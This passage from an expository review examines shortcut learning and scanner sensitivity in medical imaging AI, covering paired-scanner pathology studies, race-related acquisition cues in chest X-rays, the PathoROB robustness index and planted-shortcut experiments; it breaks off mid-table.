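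The results show clearly that a network can classify these scans well from shape alone. Calling that a shortcut is harder to justify, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and a network that detects shrinkage from the brain's outline may be using a crude but genuine sign of disease. In an earlier study from the same group, *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (Tinauer, Heber and colleagues, 2022), a simple statistical model that used only the volumes of the whole brain, grey matter and ventricles reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 82.0%.

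The brain outline left by skull-stripping would be a nuisance cue if the software cut it differently in the two groups for reasons unrelated to brain shrinkage. Researchers could test for this by skull-stripping the same scan with two different programs and comparing a trained network's outputs, without retraining it. The 2025 study did not separate such stripping errors from real shrinkage.

The accuracies also reflect how easily the network learned from each version. With the skull left in, it was more accurate on black-and-white scans at the highest threshold (78.0%) than on the greyscale scans they were made from (71.1%). Thresholding cannot add information about the disease, so it must have made the useful information easier to learn. Removing the skull may have helped for the same reason, especially since the researchers had tuned the network's design on skull-stripped greyscale scans.

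The 2022 study supports this explanation. A network trained with a penalty for relying on anything outside the brain reached 86.2% balanced accuracy with the skull left in, while an ordinary network reached 79.5% on skull-stripped scans aligned in the same way. High accuracy therefore doesn't depend on an artificial edge.

The similar accuracy of the greyscale and black-and-white networks also does not show that the greyscale network ignored texture, because it could have used both texture and shape. A more direct test would be to slightly change the contrast between grey and white matter in scans given to the trained greyscale network.

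Finally, Tinauer and colleagues based part of their argument on a lack of significant differences. After correction for multiple testing, 120 of 600 comparisons with the skull-stripped greyscale network were significant, but only 20 of these involved the four versions with the most similar performance. Each test set had about 300 scans from roughly 54 people, and the greyscale network's accuracy ranged from 74.4% to 88.0% across the middle 95% of runs. Tests of this size can miss modest differences, so a non-significant result does not show that two networks perform equally well.

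### Acquisition settings and race

Differences in how hospitals take images may also explain part of networks' ability to recognise race. Gichoya and colleagues found that body mass index and recorded diseases couldn't account for it. Lotter (2024) examined technical factors instead in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) report in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* that Lotter found settings such as the X-ray view contributed substantially.

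These settings can also affect diagnosis. According to *RadDiff* (2026), Lotter's explanation is that acquisition factors make patients of some races look less abnormal, so models miss their disease. Suppose a model gives AP films higher disease scores than PA films, whether or not the patient is ill. If one racial group has more PA films, a single threshold will wrongly clear more of its ill patients. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lotter reduced the racial gap in missed disease by choosing a separate threshold for each view.

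Changing a threshold requires no retraining, so a hospital could do it with a finished model. But this change is a correction rather than a manipulation test, because the AP and PA films usually show different patients.

Lotfinia and colleagues examined the same kind of difference in 117 chest X-ray models, each a simple classifier trained on top of one of nine unchanged image encoders. They found no significant racial difference in AUROC for any model within either of two hospitals. But the false alarm rate at the shared threshold differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, by a median of 6.

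A general upward or downward shift in one group's scores would produce this pattern. The pattern also appeared with an encoder with random weights, so it doesn't require an encoder that has learned anything about race. An acquisition cue or differences in the patients' other illnesses could cause such a shift.

Sutariya and Petersen tried to remove race-related cues through preprocessing. They retrained a network on MIMIC-CXR images after blacking out everything beyond a margin around the lungs, cropping to a rectangle around the lungs, or applying CLAHE, which evens out contrast in small tiles across the image. They then froze each network, trained a probe on it to predict race, and tested both diagnosis and race prediction on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert.

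| Preprocessing | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Diagnosis, MIMIC-CXR | Diagnosis, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Blacking out | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because it lowered a probe's AUROC for race on CheXpert while barely affecting diagnosis. However, the evidence that cropping removed racial information is weak. The probe did just as well on MIMIC-CXR after cropping as before. CheXpert was used only for external testing, so the lower score there may mean that the probe transferred less well to new images, not that the network encoded less about race.

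Cropping also had mixed effects on diagnosis. It reduced the average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups from 0.078 to 0.068 on CheXpert but increased it from 0.033 to 0.035 on MIMIC-CXR. Even a clear fall in the probe's score would have shown only that the model encoded less information about race, not that it relied less on that information for diagnosis.

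## The same patient or specimen on different scanners

In *paired acquisition*, investigators image the same patient or specimen on two or more devices, or with two or more settings, and give every version to the same model. This is the cleanest way to manipulate scanner texture because the biology stays fixed and the change in texture comes from a real device, whereas simulated noise and sharpening only approximate what a device does to an image.

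Unless a study uses the same patients or specimens on each scanner, a new scanner usually comes with new patients. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) tested a model that recognises how a laboratory preserved a tissue sample. Its accuracy was 89% on slides from its home hospital's Leica scanner, 56% on those from a Philips scanner in Augsburg and 50% on those from a 3DHISTECH scanner in Regensburg. The paper attributes the drop to the scanners, but the hospitals may also have prepared their tissue differently.

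Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, removed most of that ambiguity by using breast tumours from a single Dutch hospital. The networks had to find dividing cells and were scored by F1, which is 1 for perfect detection and falls with missed cells and false alarms. Networks trained on one scanner averaged 0.683 on new images from that scanner and 0.359 on images from another. But each scanner was used for a different 50 patients, so differences between the tumours could explain part of the gap.

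### How to run a paired comparison

Pathology suits paired acquisition because a glass slide can go through many scanners without harming the patient. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast cancer slides, one per patient, on five devices. Two of the devices were the same Hamamatsu model and served as a control, because a large difference between them would have suggested a cause other than the scanner's design.

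The next step is to align the images, because a slide never sits in exactly the same position twice. Software finds matching landmarks in two scans, then shifts, rotates and stretches one scan to fit the other. Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SCORPION*, aligned scans of 48 slides from five scanners and selected ten square regions, each 0.8 mm wide, from every slide. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, checked the alignment at ten random spots per slide and rejected poor matches. Alignment is essential for comparing small regions but matters less for a single prediction about the whole slide, and Thiringer and colleagues did not use it.

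The investigator then runs the model with its weights, decision threshold and preprocessing locked. Preprocessing can undo the pairing if it selects different tissue on different scanners. Thiringer and colleagues found that a filter for blurred areas did this on some slides, so they left it out of the test.

Finally, the investigator subtracts one output from the other for each slide. In the earlier notation, this difference is f(U, 1) − f(U, 0), where Z = 0 is one scanner and Z = 1 is the other. As with edited cues, the investigator should report the average difference, the average absolute difference and the flip rate.

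Subtracting within pairs can reveal differences that are hidden in pooled data. When Ryu and colleagues plotted the colour and brightness of all their squares together, the five scanners overlapped substantially. After they subtracted the same square's values on a reference scanner, four of the five separated clearly. Large variation in tissue from place to place had masked the scanners' effects.

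Squares from the same slide are not independent, because they share a patient and a stain. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out that a few dozen slides provide only a few dozen observations, however many pixels they contain. The SCORPION dataset has 2,400 images, but conclusions drawn from it about scanners are based on 48 slides.

### Stable rankings and shifting probabilities

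Thiringer and colleagues tested 14 image encoders: 13 pathology foundation models and one older network trained on everyday photographs. An encoder turns each small tile of a slide into a list of numbers, and a small classifier combines these lists into one prediction. They trained the classifiers on a public American collection of breast cancers, then applied them to the Stockholm slides. The classifiers predicted the tumour's grade and whether it carried each of three markers that guide treatment: the oestrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor and HER2.

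The AUROC was largely stable across scanners, although grading was somewhat worse on the device with the lowest magnification. The predicted probabilities were less stable. Suppose, for example, scanner B adds 0.10 to every probability and doctors treat patients who score at least 0.50. The AUROC would be the same on both scanners, but a patient who scores 0.45 on scanner A would score 0.55 on scanner B and be treated.

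| Patient | Has the disease | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 3 | No | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 5 | No | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 6 | No | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The patients rank in the same order on both scanners, so the AUROC is 0.89 on both. But scanner A leads to treatment for only patients 1 and 2, while scanner B also leads to treatment for patient 3, who does not need it, and patient 4, who does. From scanner A to scanner B, sensitivity rises from 67% to 100% and specificity falls from 100% to 67%.

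To look for such shifts, Thiringer and colleagues plotted each slide's probability on one scanner against its probability on another. If the scanner made no difference, the points would lie on the diagonal. For most pairs of scanners, the trend departed from it by an amount that varied with the encoder. In the examples they showed, the two identical Hamamatsu devices agreed almost perfectly, so random variation is unlikely to explain the larger shifts.

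Thiringer and colleagues call these calibration shifts, although the plots compare probabilities with each other and not with how often patients had the disease. The term is still reasonable, because if the same patients get higher probabilities on average on one scanner, at most one of the two sets can be well calibrated. The plots don't show which, if either, is.

The shifts also changed predicted classes. Thiringer and colleagues measured agreement between scanners with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if the predicted class never depends on the scanner and 0 if the scanners agree no more often than chance. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 for one encoder's HER2 predictions to 0.85 for another's oestrogen receptor predictions.

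HER2 is a rough example of what a kappa of 0.4 means in practice. Only 8.8% of the tumours were HER2-positive. If a classifier called 8.8% of slides positive on every scanner, any two scanners would agree on 84% of slides by chance alone, and a kappa of 0.4 would correspond to agreement on about 90%. Even then, more than half of the slides that were positive on one scanner would be negative on the other.

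No encoder was reliably stable across scanners. Newer and larger encoders had no consistent advantage, and the two most stable, which were trained on images paired with captions, were not among the most accurate. The study covers one kind of tumour from one hospital, so the size of the effect for other tumours and hospitals is uncertain.

A constant shift is easy to correct once it has been measured. Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, trained small networks to imitate foundation models at recognising dividing cells, then tested them on a scanner left out of training. One network had an average F1 of 0.725 with a threshold chosen on the training scanners. Adding a constant to its log odds for each new scanner raised the average to 0.762, as high as with a threshold chosen using the new scanner's labels. The scanners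 had imaged different tumours, so the devices may not account for the whole shift.

### Other evidence from rescanned slides

Ryu and colleagues used SCORPION to test networks that outline cancer and the tissue around it. They compared the outlines from each pair of scanners using the Dice score, which is 100 for identical outlines and 0 for no overlap. The average over the ten pairs of scanners was 84.9. The worst pair scored 75.6, which would matter more than the average to a hospital that uses those two scanners.

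They then retrained the networks with artificially recoloured images and a penalty for outlines that changed when only the colours did. The best version raised the average to 90.3 and the worst pair to 85.4, and also improved accuracy on a separate test set. Accuracy fell when the penalty was too strong, because a network can keep the penalty low by giving nearly the same answer for every image.

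In the study by Thiringer and colleagues, the encoder trained on everyday photographs produced the most similar representations of the same slide across scanners, but only because it represented every slide in nearly the same way. A model that gives every patient a probability of 0.30 would likewise pass any paired test, so investigators should report accuracy alongside agreement.

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six devices and predicted whether each tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene, which some drugs target. They measured cross-scanner variability by dividing the standard deviation of a specimen's log odds across scanners by the size of its average log odds, then averaging over specimens. They also developed ScanGen, a training method that pulls together the representations of one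 specimen on different scanners and pushes apart those of different specimens on the same scanner. These are the results on 224 test specimens:

| Foundation model | AUROC without ScanGen | AUROC with ScanGen | Variability without ScanGen | Variability with ScanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.768 | 0.389 | 0.121 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.744 | 0.401 | 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.443 | 0.206 |
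| Prov-GigaPath | 0.736 | 0.770 | 0.450 | 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.324 | 0.215 |

Phikon had the largest drop of the five, from 0.389 to 0.121, while Prov-GigaPath's drop was only 8%. The gains in AUROC are small enough that some may be due to chance, but they don't suggest that the steadier models became less accurate.

This measure of variability is hard to interpret clinically because it depends on how close a score is to the threshold. Log odds of 1.0 and 1.4 give a variability of 0.17, whereas 0.1 and 0.5, which are just as far apart, give 0.67. A flip rate would have shown more directly how many patients the choice of scanner affects.

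Henriksen and colleagues reported a measure close to a flip rate, in a much larger group. They trained classifiers on eight foundation models to predict whether patients with bowel cancer would have a good or poor outcome. They compared predictions from different images of the same patient, for nearly 3,000 patients from a British trial. The images came from five devices in Norway and from a second section of the tumour that a British laboratory had cut, stained and scanned. Two images of the same patient received the same class about 80% of the time with the least consistent foundation model, 86% with the next and 90% to 93% with the other six.

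Some of these pairs include the second section, so the disagreement reflects staining and small differences in tissue as well as the scanner. Strong predictions were not necessarily reliable either. Henriksen and colleagues note that it was not uncommon for images from the same patient to receive extreme scores for opposite outcomes.

Their results also show that whether a model encodes a cue is a poor indicator of how much it relies on that cue. A probe identified the scanner from every foundation model's representation with at least 98.6% accuracy. Accuracy was lowest for Hibou-L, whose predictions varied most between images. Aubreville had similarly found almost no correlation (0.039) between how easily the scanner could be identified from a network's features and how well the network detected dividing cells.

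The same caution applies to corrections that investigators judge only by a model's representations. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, used the SCORPION pairs to learn how scanners shift representations, and reduced the distance between representations from different scanners by 16.3% to 38.5%. This may make diagnoses more consistent across scanners, but testing that requires comparing the diagnoses.

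### Close agreement on prostate biopsies

Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on the other side in *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*. They scanned 339 prostate biopsy slides from 185 patients in the Kurdistan region of Iraq on Hamamatsu, Leica and Grundium devices. Three models graded every scan. One was a network built for the task, and the other two used the foundation models UNI and Virchow2.

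Agreement between pairs of scanners on the cancer's grade, measured by weighted kappa, averaged 0.956 for the purpose-built network, 0.929 for Virchow2 and 0.905 for UNI. For the more detailed Gleason score, the averages were 0.941, 0.899 and 0.872. Most slides received the same grade on all three scanners, and most differences were a single step. These results could considerably reassure a hospital that wanted only a grade from these models.

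Thiringer and colleagues also tested UNI and Virchow2, among other encoders, so the choice of foundation model alone can't explain why the two studies reached such different conclusions.

Part of the contrast comes from what the studies measured. The weighted kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its distance, so with six categories, from benign to grade 5, a one-step difference counts only 1/25 as much as the largest possible one. Fleiss' kappa counts every change of class in full. The prostate study also compared grades rather than probabilities. A shift in probability from 0.60 to 0.75 leaves the grade unchanged, so the shifts that Thiringer and colleagues found could have occurred in the prostate study without affecting its result.

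The mix of cases also raised agreement, because 48% of the biopsies were benign and clearly benign slides are easy to grade consistently. The purpose-built network's agreement with the main pathologist was 0.869 for all slides but 0.640 for the cancers alone. Agreement between scanners might also be lower for the cancers, where the exact grade affects treatment.

The effect of changing scanners probably also depends on the task. Pathologists grade prostate cancer from the shapes and arrangement of glands, which are large and visible on any scanner. Predicting a gene mutation or a patient's survival from a slide relies on fainter signs, so a small change in texture may be enough to change the result. Henriksen and colleagues found some evidence that the task matters. Virchow2's classifications agreed at least 90% of the time for survival but only 83% for the spread of cancer to the lymph nodes,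 even though the lymph node test used just two scanners and no second sections.

Several design choices in the prostate models would also have reduced the effect of texture. The models used images at 1.0 micrometre per pixel, compared with 0.435 in the breast cancer study, and coarser pixels average out fine grain. Each grade was the majority vote of ten versions of a model. The developers trained the models on 51,247 prostate biopsies, whereas the breast cancer classifiers had at most 825 training slides.

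The choice of devices is another possible reason. In the breast cancer study, the researchers matched each slide's representation on one scanner to the closest representation from another. Between the two Hamamatsu devices, the match was almost always the same slide. Between the lower-magnification Grundium and the Philips, it was the same slide 81.8% of the time for the best encoder and 25.8% for the worst. The prostate study used neither of those two devices, and all three of its scanners worked at the same magnification.

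No study has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. Scanner differences can affect prostate grading too. *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners* tests a way of standardising scanners' colours for this task, on the premise that inconsistent slide images degrade AI performance. Results from one set of scanners and one kind of output therefore can't replace tests of other scanners and outputs.

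### CT, MRI and phantoms

CT allows even closer pairing than rescanning a slide, because the scanner's raw measurements can be processed with several reconstruction kernels, each producing a complete set of images. The patient receives no extra radiation and can't move between versions. *Multipath cycleGAN for harmonization of paired and unpaired low‐dose lung computed tomography* uses such scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, an American study of current and former smokers. Participants had images from both a "hard" (sharp) and a "soft" (smooth) kernel, and the two versions align pixel for pixel.

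Investigators with access to the raw data can reconstruct the same scan in several ways. *Performance of a Deep Learning Reconstruction Method on Clinical Chest–Abdomen–Pelvis Scans* reconstructs each scan with a traditional method, an iterative method and a neural network at three levels of smoothing, keeping slice thickness and field of view the same. If a fixed disease model processed all five versions, any difference in its output would come from the reconstruction.

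These two papers compare or convert images but do not test a disease model, so they show how such a test could be designed but not what it would find. There is reason to expect the kernel to have an effect. *Assessing the influence of kernel selection on chest computed tomography image quality* notes that smooth kernels have given better results in computer-aided detection, while research on lung nodules tends to favour sharp ones. Soliman's real kernel pairs also changed nodules' measured texture far more than a simulation did. However, kernel pairs show only the effect of the software, not that of the detector, the X-ray tube or the radiation dose.

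MRI uses no ionising radiation, so the same person can have scans at several hospitals. In a *travelling-subject study*, volunteers visit each site within a short period, and investigators compare each person's results across sites. Each volunteer should also have two scans on one machine, because head position and the body vary from day to day. Suppose a dementia model gives a volunteer probabilities of 0.10 and 0.12 on two visits to site A and 0.25 at site B. The difference of 0.02 suggests how much the model's output ordinarily varies between visits, so most of the rise at site B is probably due to the site.

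This design is expensive, and a few healthy volunteers are easier to recruit than many patients. Scans of healthy volunteers can show whether a scanner causes false alarms, but not whether it makes the model miss disease.

Eye photography allows paired tests in larger groups. *retinalysis-vascx* (2026) compares blood vessel measurements from photographs of the same eye taken with different cameras during one Rotterdam Study visit. It reports agreement for each pair of cameras and excludes comparisons with fewer than 50 pairs of measurements. Researchers could use the same photographs to test a disease classifier.

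A *phantom* is a manufactured object with known contents that stands in for a patient. Investigators can scan it as often as they like, at any radiation dose. Viry, Monnin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of deep-learning iterative reconstruction combined with high-frequency kernels in CT*, scanned three phantoms at doses from 0.8 to 15 milligray (mGy) and reconstructed the images in several ways. They measured resolution, noise and the visibility of artificial lesions 3 and 5 mm across.

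Phantoms work well for measuring how devices differ because their true properties are known. They are less useful for testing a disease model trained on human anatomy. If the model's output on a plastic cylinder changes between scanners, the change may be due to the unfamiliar input and would never occur in a patient.

Comparing the same patient on different machines is hardest with ordinary X-rays. A second exposure taken only to test software is difficult to justify ethically, because it adds a small risk and does not benefit the patient. Investigators can instead reprocess stored detector data, which changes the sharpening and contrast but not the machine. They can also use pairs of X-rays that a patient needed anyway, taken close together on different machines, but the disease may have changed in between, and the patient may have been imaged on a different machine because they became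 sicker.

### What rescanning leaves out

Rescanning a slide changes the scanner but not how the laboratory cut and stained the tissue. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses a public set of tissue samples prepared with 13 staining protocols and imaged on seven scanners. Seven foundation models had to match a small square of tissue in one version of a sample to the right one of 256 candidates in another. They were right 75% to 98% of the time when only the scanner changed and 56% to 83% when only the stain changed. Part of that gap arises because each stain needed its own thin slice of tissue, and neighbouring slices don't contain exactly the same cells. Even so, a model that passes a scanner test could fail on slides from another laboratory.

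In radiology, repeating only the reconstruction can't reveal whether a model relies on the patient's position, the view or the reason for the scan, because all three stay the same. For example, a model might use the look of a portable X-ray as a sign of severe illness. Reprocessing the image may remove the machine's sharpening but leave the enlarged heart outline of an AP view, which the model could still use.

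A paired test can establish that a model relies on the scanner's appearance, but not by itself that the model learned a shortcut. That would also require the appearance to be associated with the disease in the training data. Henriksen and colleagues trained survival models on slides that were each scanned on the same two devices, so neither device was more common among patients with poor outcomes. The predictions still varied between scanners. This could be because the models are fragile, or because staining differed between the hospitals in the training data in a way that resembles a difference between scanners.

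To connect scanner sensitivity to a shortcut, investigators need to know which scanner produced each training image and how common the disease was among each scanner's images. If 30% of the training images from scanner A showed the disease and 5% of those from scanner B did, a model that had learned the shortcut should score the same specimen higher when it is scanned on A. A shift in the opposite direction would point to another cause.

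## Experiments that plant a shortcut in training

Researchers can also create the association between a cue and the disease themselves by choosing how often the two appear together in the training data. They then test the trained model on images in which the association is absent or reversed. Zech and colleagues did this by varying the pneumonia rates in the training data from two hospitals.

Researchers can plant a link between a cue and a disease in two ways. They can add an artificial cue, such as a tag, to most of the images from patients with the disease. Or they can leave the images unchanged and select patients so that an existing cue, such as a hospital's way of staining tissue, is more common among those with the disease.

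Suppose 95% of the diseased training images and 5% of the healthy ones have the cue, and a model learns only the cue. Its AUROC will be 0.95 on new images with the same proportions, 0.50 on images where the cue is equally common in both groups, and 0.05 on images where the proportions are reversed. A model that ignores the cue should have about the same AUROC on all three.

Because researchers know which cue they planted, they can use the resulting model as a *positive control*, a case in which a detection method should find a shortcut. A model trained without the link is a negative control, and a method that reports a shortcut in it is unreliable. Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations in this way. A model may not learn the planted cue, so researchers should first confirm that it has, for example with the reversed test.

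### The robustness index

PathoROB is a public benchmark that applies this design to pathology foundation models, using hospitals as the cue. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a preprint, and *Nature Communications* published the study in June 2026. It covers 20 models and about 100,000 patches (small squares of tissue) from 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres.

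According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the study, simple classifiers could identify a patch's hospital from the models' representations with 88% to 98% accuracy, which shows that the models encode the hospital. The *robustness index* measures whether patches have similar representations because they share a biological class or because they share a hospital.

To calculate it, researchers take one patch and find its *k* nearest neighbours, the patches with the most similar representations, leaving out any from the same slide. They count the neighbours of the same class from another hospital (SO, for "same class, other hospital"), which are evidence that biology dominates. They also count the neighbours of another class from the same hospital (OS), which are evidence that the hospital dominates. They ignore neighbours that share both properties or neither, because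 these can't separate the two influences. They then add up the counts for all patches:

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS).

Here is an example with three patches and *k* = 5:

| Patch | Same class, other hospital | Other class, same hospital | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Normal, hospital B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Tumour, hospital B | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 10 |

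The index is 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.60. A value above 0.5 means biology outweighs the hospital, and 1 means no neighbour of another class came from the patch's own hospital. The third patch does not affect the result.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that models trained on more data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692). *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) used an earlier version of the index, which divided the number of same-class neighbours by the number of same-hospital neighbours. Of the ten models tested, only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with a ratio of 1.2.

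Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, calculated the index for 20 encoders, most of them well known, on PathoROB data. These are five of them, with the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier at recognising tumours and hospitals in lymph nodes:

| Encoder | Tumour accuracy | Hospital accuracy | Index, lymph nodes | Index, oesophagus |
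|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 0.954 |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.662 | 0.951 |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.108 | 0.880 |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | 0.741 |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100% | 0.013 | 0.624 |

UNI recognised tumours almost as well as Virchow2 did, but its index for lymph nodes was far lower. An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown this difference. The index also depends heavily on the dataset, so a single value can't describe an encoder in general.

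Grisi and colleagues also found that only 10% to 46% of patches in the lymph node data contributed to the index, depending on the encoder. The rest, like the third patch in the example, contributed nothing, usually because all their nearest neighbours shared both their class and their hospital. The first informative neighbour typically ranked about 149th, but the index used only the nearest 11.

Their alternative, CRoMa, searches as far as necessary to find the five nearest neighbours of each informative kind. If *d*(SO) and *d*(OS) are the average distances to them, the patch's margin is

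[*d*(OS) − *d*(SO)] / [*d*(OS) + *d*(SO)].

With distances of 0.3 for OS and 0.2 for SO, the margin is 0.2, and the positive sign means that biology dominates. CRoMa ranked the encoders in much the same order as the index, but it gives every patch a score. In the lymph node data, the share of patches for which biology did not dominate ranged from 9.2% for GenBio-PathFM to 99.3% for Hibou-L.

### Linking hospitals to diagnoses

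The index describes an encoder before anyone has trained it to make a diagnosis. To find out what happens after training, PathoROB keeps the encoder unchanged and trains simple classifiers on its representations while strengthening the link between hospital and diagnosis.

*Cramér's V* measures the link between hospital and tumour status from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 100 patches, and half of the 200 patches show a tumour. If each hospital supplies 50 of the tumour patches, V is 0. If A supplies 75 and B supplies 25, V is 0.5. If A supplies all of them, V is 1. The totals for each class and hospital stay the same throughout, so a fall in accuracy can't come from having fewer examples.

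The classifiers are then tested on new patches from the same hospitals, with the classes balanced so that the hospital no longer predicts the class, and separately on patches from hospitals that were not in the training data.

When Grisi and colleagues repeated this experiment, encoders with a higher robustness index lost less accuracy as the link grew stronger. Across three datasets, the rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.92 when the test patches came from the training hospitals and 0.65 to 0.84 when they came from new hospitals, where accuracy also depends on how well a classifier generalizes to unfamiliar images.

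They also tested four whole-slide encoders on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres. To compare the losses fairly, they counted only accuracy above chance. On a two-class task, a classifier that falls from 60% to 50% has lost everything it had learned, while a fall from 95% to 79% is a loss of about a third, even though both are drops of a sixth in raw accuracy. Averaged over all strengths of the link, the loss on the training hospitals ranged from 6.5% for MOOZY to 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath.

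BIFOLD describes one error from the PathoROB study in which a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal. The patch came from a hospital that the model had learned to associate with healthy tissue. The error shows that image features specific to a hospital can override obvious signs of cancer, though a single patch can't establish how common such errors are.

De Jong and colleagues had earlier looked for a pattern in such errors. They classified each patch by the cancer type of its nearest neighbours, then checked which neighbours had caused the wrong answers. They limited this check to breast and colon cancer because all five hospitals had supplied both. If the hospital made no difference, about one in five of the misleading neighbours should have come from the same hospital as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours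 did. The hospital could therefore mislead the classifier even when every hospital supplied both cancers.

Grisi and colleagues also found that the more easily a nearest-neighbour classifier could recognise the hospital, the lower an encoder's index was (a rank correlation of −0.95 for lymph nodes). This seems to conflict with evidence from Henriksen and colleagues that whether a model encodes a cue is a poor guide to whether it relies on that cue. The two findings probably differ because a nearest-neighbour classifier measures how prominent the hospital is in the representation, not just whether it is encoded. PathoROB then makes the hospital useful for diagnosis, so training favours a new classifier that uses whatever is prominent.

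BIFOLD reports that corrections applied after pretraining substantially reduced but did not eliminate the errors caused by hospital signatures. More recently, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* trained seven encoders to give matching patches similar representations across scanners and stains. The encoders' average index ranged from 0.47 to 0.86 before this training and from 0.84 to 0.91 after it, while the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classification by biological class hardly changed. The researchers used the index to choose which version of each encoder to keep, so the gains may be slightly inflated.

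Another fine-tuned encoder, Mascaret, ranks first in *croma*, the software that Grisi and colleagues released. In lymph nodes, its median margin was 0.29, compared with 0.11 for Midnight-12k, the encoder it is based on. The average margin for the worst tenth of patches rose from −0.35 to −0.02. As of September 2026, Mascaret's developers had not published their training method, so it is hard to judge whether the improvement would extend to other data.

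### Varying how much a model encodes

In 2023, Brown and colleagues used planted links to check a detection method they called shortcut testing. The method tests whether performance gaps between patients of different ages grow when a model encodes age more strongly. Age can be medically relevant, so they counted its influence as a shortcut only if it made performance less equal without considerably improving it.

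Their networks had a shared set of layers followed by two outputs, one for the disease and one for age. During training, the researchers used the error in predicting age to make the shared layers encode age more strongly or, by reversing the error's sign, to remove it. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings of this training signal. They then froze the shared layers and trained a probe to predict age from them. A smaller probe error meant that the network encoded more about age.

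Finally, they correlated the probe's error with how unequally the networks performed across ages. A negative correlation suggests a shortcut, because it means the networks that encoded more about age performed less equally across ages.

To check the method, they removed some patients from a collection of NIH chest X-rays so that the age difference between those with and without fluid around the lungs grew or disappeared. They did not alter the images. They also applied the method to a skin model that recognised acne.

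| Training data | Average age difference between ill and other patients | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, ages balanced | Approximately none | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Chest X-rays, original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Chest X-rays, link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Skin images, acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The method passed both controls, detecting the planted shortcut and flagging none in the balanced data. Ordinary testing would have made the strengthened link look like an improvement, because the average AUROC was 0.901 with it and 0.882 with the original data.

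The acne test may have missed a weak effect. Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut did not explain the model's unequal performance, even though age was strongly linked to acne and the model encoded age. But the correlation of −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that they counted as a shortcut in the original X-rays, and only the X-ray result passed the usual threshold for significance.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation also doesn't measure how much harm a shortcut causes. Removing age information sometimes lowered overall performance, and a worse model may have smaller gaps between groups for that reason alone. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding networks with an AUROC below 0.8.

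### How planted shortcuts respond to countermeasures

Planted links also let researchers compare methods for preventing shortcuts fairly, because they can test every method against the same shortcut. The February 2026 benchmark *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* did this. *Feature disentanglement* divides a model's representation into one part for the disease and another for the cue, and penalises any statistical dependence between them.

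The benchmark used handwritten digits and two medical datasets. In chest X-rays from CheXpert, the disease was fluid around the lungs and the cue was the patient's sex. In cross-sectional scans of the retina, the disease was drusen (small deposits under the retina), and the cue was an artificial filter that removed a narrow band of detail. In each training set, 95% of the images followed the planted link. The table gives the AUROC for the disease when the test images had no link or the reverse one:

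| Training method | X-rays, no link | X-rays, reversed | Retina, no link | Retina, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
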